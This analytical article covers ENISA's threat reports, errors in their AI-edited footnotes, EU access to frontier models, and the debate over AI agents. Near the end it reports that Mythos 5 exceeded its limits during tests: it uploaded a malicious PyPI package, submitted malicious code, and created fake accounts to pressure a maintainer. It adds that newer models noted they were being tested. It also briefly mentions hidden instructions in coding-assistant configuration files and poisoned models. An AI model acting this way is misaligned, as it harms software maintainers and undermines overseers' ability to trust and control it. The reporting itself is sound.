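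ENISA's headline figure for phishing also makes it look far more dominant than the confirmed intrusions do. The 2025 edition lists phishing as the way in for about 60 per cent of observed cases, against 21.3 per cent for the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Only 27 per cent of the phishing cases are known to have led to an intrusion, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the vulnerability cases. If both shares refer to the same set of cases, as they appear to, that makes about 16 confirmed intrusions through phishing and 15 through vulnerabilities in every 100 cases. The real gap may be wider, because the outcome of most of the phishing cases is unknown.

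The rest of the AI chapter is more careful, and its title is "Predictable use of AI". It brings together three different things:

- **AI as a tool.** Criminals used AI to write phishing emails, imitate voices on the phone and help develop malware. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, mainly as research assistants. One North Korean group generated convincing LinkedIn profiles.
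- **AI as bait.** Fraudsters set up fake websites for popular AI products, such as the video generator Kling AI, and infected the people who downloaded from them. An attack like this need not involve any AI at all.
- **AI as a target.** Attackers planted poisoned models and software packages where developers would find them. Researchers also showed how to hide malicious instructions in the configuration files that AI coding assistants read.

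Boutemeur and colleagues judged from public evidence that misuse of AI tools was more common than direct attempts to compromise AI systems. ENISA's guidance from 2020 to 2023 was therefore mostly about the rarer problem, attacks on AI systems, although Boutemeur and colleagues expected companies' growing use of AI to give attackers more targets.

### Why ENISA reissued the report

ENISA now offers version 1.2 of the 2025 edition. Its log records two changes, in December 2025 and January 2026, both described only as "References edited". ENISA was probably correcting faulty references. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found that many source links in two ENISA reports from October and November did not work. Der Spiegel reported that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were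 wrong. That report is probably the Threat Landscape, which came out in October and has 492 footnotes.

Websites often move or delete pages, so a dead link alone proves little. The researchers suspected AI because some of the addresses looked invented. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page and contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. Christian Dietrich, a professor who checked the reports, said one click would have been enough to notice the problem.

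ENISA admitted "deficiencies", cited human error and said that staff had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports* adds that the agency, under Lepassaar's leadership, blamed accidental changes to the links during that editing. This is possible, since a language model asked to tidy a text can also change the links in it. It would mean that the sources behind the broken links were real, but that nobody at ENISA had checked the AI's edits before publication.

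The wrong footnotes, about 5 per cent of the total, do not invalidate the incident counts, which come from a separate dataset. They are a bigger problem for the passages on AI, where ENISA relies almost entirely on other people's research and readers need the links to check it. Repairing links was not enough, because the summary of version 1.2 still has the exaggerated wording of the 80 per cent claim, even though the claim's footnote leads to the right company.

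ENISA added a disclaimer to the next edition. It states that experts reviewed everything AI had helped to collect or process, that the report contains no AI-generated content, and that all references were accessible at the time of publication.

### The 2026 edition

ENISA published that edition on 22 September 2026. DDoS attacks made up 51.3 per cent of recorded incidents, and ideology was the motive in 57.3 per cent. Public administration was again the most frequent victim, with 31.8 per cent of incidents, and Pogorelec reports that 81.8 per cent of those were DDoS attacks. Financially motivated activity accounted for 29.3 per cent, but ENISA considered it, particularly ransomware, the most damaging in the short term. A ransomware attack on one Swedish IT supplier affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities.

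ENISA observed that criminals, state-linked groups and the operators of information manipulation campaigns continued to integrate AI into their activities, but the summary gives no number for AI. In its press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, ENISA adds that it expects attackers to use emerging AI models more. Lepassaar's statement in the release is about how threats spread through shared digital services and does not mention AI.

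Leaving out a number was probably wise, because a victim who keeps a phishing email can show what it said but usually not whether a person or a model wrote it. DDoS attacks, the largest category, offer no better evidence of AI's effect, since they depend mainly on a large supply of hijacked or rented computers. Changes in the total number of attacks therefore cannot show whether AI is making them more common or whether the danger has passed.

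The new percentages are also not comparable with the previous year's 60 per cent for phishing and 21.3 per cent for vulnerability exploitation. The summary gives phishing as 77.8 per cent, apparently of social engineering, and vulnerability exploitation as 60.4 per cent, apparently of the routes to unauthorised access.

### The state of cybersecurity in November 2026

According to Kitson's *European cyber security watchdog* (2026), ENISA's latest two-yearly report under NIS2, published on 10 November 2026, covers 2025 and 2026 and rates the threat level as "substantial". EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) explains that this means organisations may be direct targets or exposed through recently discovered vulnerabilities, and that serious disruption of essential services or EU institutions is a realistic possibility. That description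 would fit most recent years, so the rating is too coarse to show a change caused by AI.

Member states scored an average of 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's cybersecurity index, and most had reached what the agency calls a mature or advanced level. Because the index measures maturity, capabilities and resources rather than how many attacks succeed, a country can improve its score while its losses grow.

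AI featured heavily in the coverage. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) led with the speed and scale that AI gives attackers, but noted that it also creates opportunities for defenders. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı* matched the incident data more closely, describing ideology as the main cause of incidents and AI as multiplying their effect.

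Lepassaar said the findings showed "the need for timely information sharing and coordination", and he called for closer policy alignment in critical sectors. ENISA linked this call to frontier AI models and to cyber incidents affecting refrigeration systems. The Threat Landscape cannot provide timely information, since the 2026 edition appeared almost nine months after the last incident it covers.

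## Frontier AI models in 2026: ENISA's advice, its tests and Lepassaar's view of AI agents

ENISA's threat reports describe past attacks. In 2026 the agency also had to advise on frontier AI models, the most capable ones available or in development. It wrote its main advice before it could try the model that worried European politicians most.

### Five months of waiting for Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it described as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A programme called Project Glasswing let selected organisations test the model before a wider release, but ENISA was not one of them.

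In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They warned that EU rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. The Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei said "We need to have equivalent firepower" in a debate covered by Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

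Hans de Vries spoke to MEPs for ENISA that month. "Difficult times lie ahead," he said, because many organisations would face more attacks and more software and hardware problems (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). He also acknowledged the difficulty of "legacy environments", old systems still in use. Access to Mythos would not solve that problem, since finding a flaw is of limited use if the product's maker no longer issues updates.

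De Vries, a former member of ENISA's Management Board, has been the agency's chief cybersecurity and operations officer since April 2024, according to ONE Conference's *Hans de Vries*. Before that, he ran the Dutch national cybersecurity centre for almost a decade. He also handled much of ENISA's contact with AI companies. ENISA's *External Meeting Calendar* lists him, but not Lepassaar, at meetings with OpenAI on 19 May and Anthropic on 8 June 2026.

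Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and told it by the end of the month that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms and on a secure way to use the model. An ENISA source told Pisonero Hernández that access "has not yet been confirmed" (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

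In June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which barred foreign nationals, including EU customers, from using them. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* adds that Washington later restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, then withdrew both restrictions. The restrictions meant that an agreement with a company might not be enough to secure access for ENISA.

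Accounts differ on when access began. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, wrote in early July that ENISA already had restricted access, probably referring to the offer. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it" (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had only just provided the access it promised three months earlier.

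OpenAI was much faster than Anthropic. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. The comparison is a little unfair, because the export controls and security negotiations account for an unknown part of Anthropic's delay.

### What the tests are for

ENISA is testing Mythos 5's ability to find vulnerabilities, according to Nieuws.nl. In October, Lepassaar told Politico that the agency was also testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA also has access to Google's advanced models.

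The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, is separately studying the capabilities, limitations and risks of Chinese, American and European models, though an official said that safety and security were not the study's main focus. According to Stanciuc, the JRC keeps the Chinese models on its own secure machines, and the Commission has no plans to adopt them for everyday tasks.

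Open-weight models deserve this attention even if they are weaker than Mythos. Anthropic can watch for suspicious use of Mythos and close an account, but nobody can do this when a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

Neither ENISA nor the Commission has announced any findings. The Next Web noted that they also haven't disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to write an exploit that it could easily write with them off, so only a test with them off measures what the model is capable of, rather than what an ordinary customer could do with it. It is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

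### Why fixing flaws is now the bottleneck

ENISA gave its main advice in a July 2026 paper, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*. ENISA argues that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, from years or months to potentially hours or minutes. Checking, approving and installing fixes has not sped up nearly as much.

Publishing a patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. They can then attack any customer who has not installed the update. The faster AI does this analysis, the less time customers have to update. Frontier models can also combine several minor flaws into one working attack, so it is no longer safe to leave all the minor ones for later.

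In one example from the paper, an unnamed organisation that ENISA consulted recorded about 80 vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue in the first quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded close to 500, or between five and six a day. When it started using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day, roughly a 90-fold increase.

If checking each report took half an hour, 500 a day would keep about 31 people busy full-time before anyone wrote a patch. The rate probably can't last, because over a quarter it would add up to 45,000 vulnerabilities, more than the CVE catalogue gained in all of 2024. The organisation may have been working through flaws that had built up over many years, and ENISA does not make clear whether all 500 received catalogue numbers. The example is good evidence of a sudden overload, but weaker evidence that the number of reports has permanently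 risen.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software are especially vulnerable to such overloads. A platform that coordinates rewards for reporting flaws paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty after a surge of AI-assisted reports of mixed quality. Industry contacts have since told ENISA that the quality has improved greatly. This is good for security, but means maintainers can no longer dismiss most of the reports as noise.

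### Automatic patching and outages

Many organisations have a committee that approves changes to important systems. ENISA doubts that such committees can act in the few minutes an automated attack may leave them, and expects that providers of critical services may have to install patches automatically. A faulty patch could then be installed untested and break a system.

An organisation deciding whether to install an update at once or test it first can compare the expected losses. The expected loss from waiting is the chance of an attack during the delay multiplied by the damage it would do. The expected loss from installing at once is the chance that the untested update breaks something multiplied by the cost of the outage. Suppose a week's delay carries a 2 per cent chance of a break-in costing 1 million euros, and immediate installation a 1 per cent chance of an outage costing 500,000 euros.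 The expected losses are 20,000 and 5,000 euros, so installing at once is better. If an outage would cost 5 million euros, as it might at a power station, the expected loss from installing at once rises to 50,000 euros and waiting is better.

AI makes an attack more likely while a patch is delayed, but it also makes faulty updates more likely if it writes patches that nobody has time to check. ENISA goes too far when it describes an AI-driven breach as a "near-certainty". It recommends the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw and is useful because that risk varies so much. Where an operator cannot patch quickly, ENISA suggests closer monitoring and dividing the network into sections, so that one break-in does not expose everything.

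### What ENISA recommends

At EU level, ENISA wants common benchmarks for the hacking abilities of advanced models, including tests on simulated networks and of chained attacks. It also suggests that authorities pool anonymised incident reports, malware samples and similar data to train European defensive models. This data could also give the EU bargaining power when it buys AI from foreign companies.

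ENISA advises national authorities to scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses themselves and to require its operators to show during annual audits that they meet "zero-trust" baselines. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, even one from inside the network. ENISA also advises governments to prepare for many serious incidents at once, when every victim qualifies for help but the national response team cannot assist them all.

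Defenders should act as if attackers were already inside their systems. ENISA wants them to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes, with AI sorting the alerts and people firmly in control. Those aims are hard to combine because a person can't study every alert in a few minutes. An organisation would have to decide in advance which actions its software may take alone. For example, it could let the software disconnect a single laptop but require a person to approve shutting down a hospital network.

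### How strong the evidence is

ENISA wrote the first draft of its paper on 4 May and last edited it on 18 and 19 June, months before the Commission confirmed its access to Mythos 5. The paper therefore relies on consultations and other people's research, and its figures on the speed of attacks come largely from the security industry. ENISA reports that attackers can build an exploit for a new flaw within 15 minutes of disclosure, and that the median time from break-in to data theft has fallen to 72 minutes. It cites a blog post by Suzu Labs, a security company, for the claim that exploits may appear before patches.

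Security companies know a lot about attacks, but the customers who call them for help may have suffered worse attacks than most, and the companies also sell the remedies. Palo Alto Networks found that in 75 per cent of breaches, logs existed that should have revealed the attack, but the signals were scattered across different tools. ENISA quotes this figure and then recommends platforms that bring such data together, which Palo Alto and its competitors sell. The advice may still be right, and public bodies with nothing to sell, including CERT-EU and the Dutch cybersecurity centre, share the broader concern about speed.

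ENISA also expected open-weight models to reach a similar level of capability within 9 to 12 months, between about March and June 2027, citing AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro has since scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, against 33 per cent for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). It would have scored 90.5 per cent if its developer had not removed material on cyberattacks from its training. Its weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). One test does not prove that Kimi matches Mythos, but ENISA's forecast now looks reasonable, and open-weight models could even reach that level sooner.

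### The Commission's Action Plan

On the day ENISA released its paper, the Commission adopted a plan for the whole EU. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains nine key actions but no new legislation. ENISA has a part in most of the dated ones:

| Task | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in defence | ENISA with other EU bodies | From the third quarter of 2026 |
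| Adapting vulnerability management to AI | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Blueprint for access to advanced models | Commission with ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the JRC | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | ENISA with partners | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Grand Challenge on AI-assisted repair of flaws | Commission, in cooperation with ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

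The blueprint responds to the Mythos affair. It will set criteria for which European organisations should get access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and set out what to do if a company or a foreign government cuts them off. It will not oblige AI companies to do anything. Bertuzzi reported that critics see the plan as a typical EU paperwork exercise. Their criticism is partly fair, but the June export controls gave the Commission a good reason to have a contingency plan, even if it can't force anyone to restore access.

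The testing platform will let hospitals, banks and energy companies try AI tools on simulated networks without endangering real ones. Participants must arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs, while ENISA decides who may take part and combines the results. The open-source campaign will match important projects with sponsors that can offer skilled people or AI tools, to help overloaded volunteer maintainers.

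The plan is at an early stage. ENISA's July paper provides some of the promised guidance, and the Single Reporting Platform opened in September. In October ENISA and the JRC were still building the testing platform, which Stanciuc said was due by the end of the year. The plan gives ENISA all this work but does not mention extra staff.

### What Article 55 covers

The Commission's strongest powers over frontier models come from the AI Act. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice commit to treating large-scale cyberattacks as one of these risks.

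These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request information, examine a model and demand better safeguards. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, take a model off the EU market. The Act does not cover military uses. According to Bertuzzi, AI companies dispute whether the rules apply before a model reaches the market, when an evaluation would be most useful.

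Article 55 gives ENISA no right to examine a model, and Regnier attributed the agency's access to Mythos 5 to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The Next Web's description of that access as an early example of Article 55 being applied is therefore misleading. The Action Plan also assigns the assessment of a model's risks to a separate EU evaluation capacity, planned for 2027, while ENISA's platform will test whether a model is useful to defenders.

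### AI as a tool for attack and defence

Lepassaar sees AI as a tool that both attackers and defenders can use. In June 2023, when he called for closer scrutiny of AI systems, ENISA recommended test beds to improve AI-based security tools, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks*. Before the 2024 elections, he spoke about AI mainly as a source of disinformation. By autumn 2026, he had shifted his emphasis to software flaws.

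Lepassaar gave his fullest recent account in an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, which Daily Baltic summarised in *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026). He said that models trained on large amounts of open-source code can be very effective at finding vulnerabilities and are fairly good at exploiting them. Fixing the flaws often takes more time and human work. Experts compare current AI to a hacker given a powerful boost.

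Attackers and defenders can use the same tool, but it helps attackers more, because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to repair many and then wait for customers to install the patches. This could change in the defenders' favour as more companies use AI to check their code before release, since customers don't have to patch flaws that were fixed before they got the product. ENISA expects such gains in the long run but regards older products as the immediate problem.

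### Lepassaar on agents and loss of control

The ERR interview also covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. For months there had been reports of agents breaking into computer systems, including Australian government databases. The week before, AI researchers and company executives had warned at the United Nations that AI could escape human control and seriously threaten humanity.

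Lepassaar said this did not accurately describe how agents work. An agent is a program that uses a language model in repeated cycles to plan, check the result and adjust, until it reaches a goal people have set. It is not conscious and does not act independently. Problems arise when people give it too much freedom, misjudge what it can do or design it badly. He described the loopholes that agents exploit as overly flexible instructions.

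Virkkunen had taken a different view in August. Anadolu Agency's *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor* reports that she called the loss of human control the most serious security threat from AI and wanted models to be evaluated continuously, even after their release.

Some of the evidence supports Lepassaar. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during evaluations that people had misconfigured. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. A correct configuration would have prevented the upload.

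His explanation fits less easily with a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. During the test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). But it had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, which is the kind of excess freedom Lepassaar described.

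But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. The missing information therefore did not cause the attacks, and clearer instructions of that kind would not have been enough to prevent them. Anthropic itself called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is uncertain how much their behaviour would improve outside a test.

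Lepassaar has good reason to deny that agents need a mind of their own to cause trouble. Warnings about loss of control do not depend on consciousness either, because a program can pursue a goal in ways its users never wanted, and become hard to stop, without being aware of anything. The disagreement is over whether people can prevent this by setting better limits. Lepassaar's account implies that they largely can. Those who fear a loss of control expect more capable agents to find ways around the limits, including limits that their developers believed were secure.

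Both views support many of the same precautions for today's agents. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, tests should run on isolated networks, and a person should approve actions that are hard to reverse. In its July paper, ENISA goes further than Lepassaar did in the interview and asks developers to train models to be "structurally constrained", with limits stronger than an ordinary guardrail. The UK replays support that advice, because a company that uses an agent can restrict its permissions but usually has to rely on the developer to correct how the model behaves.
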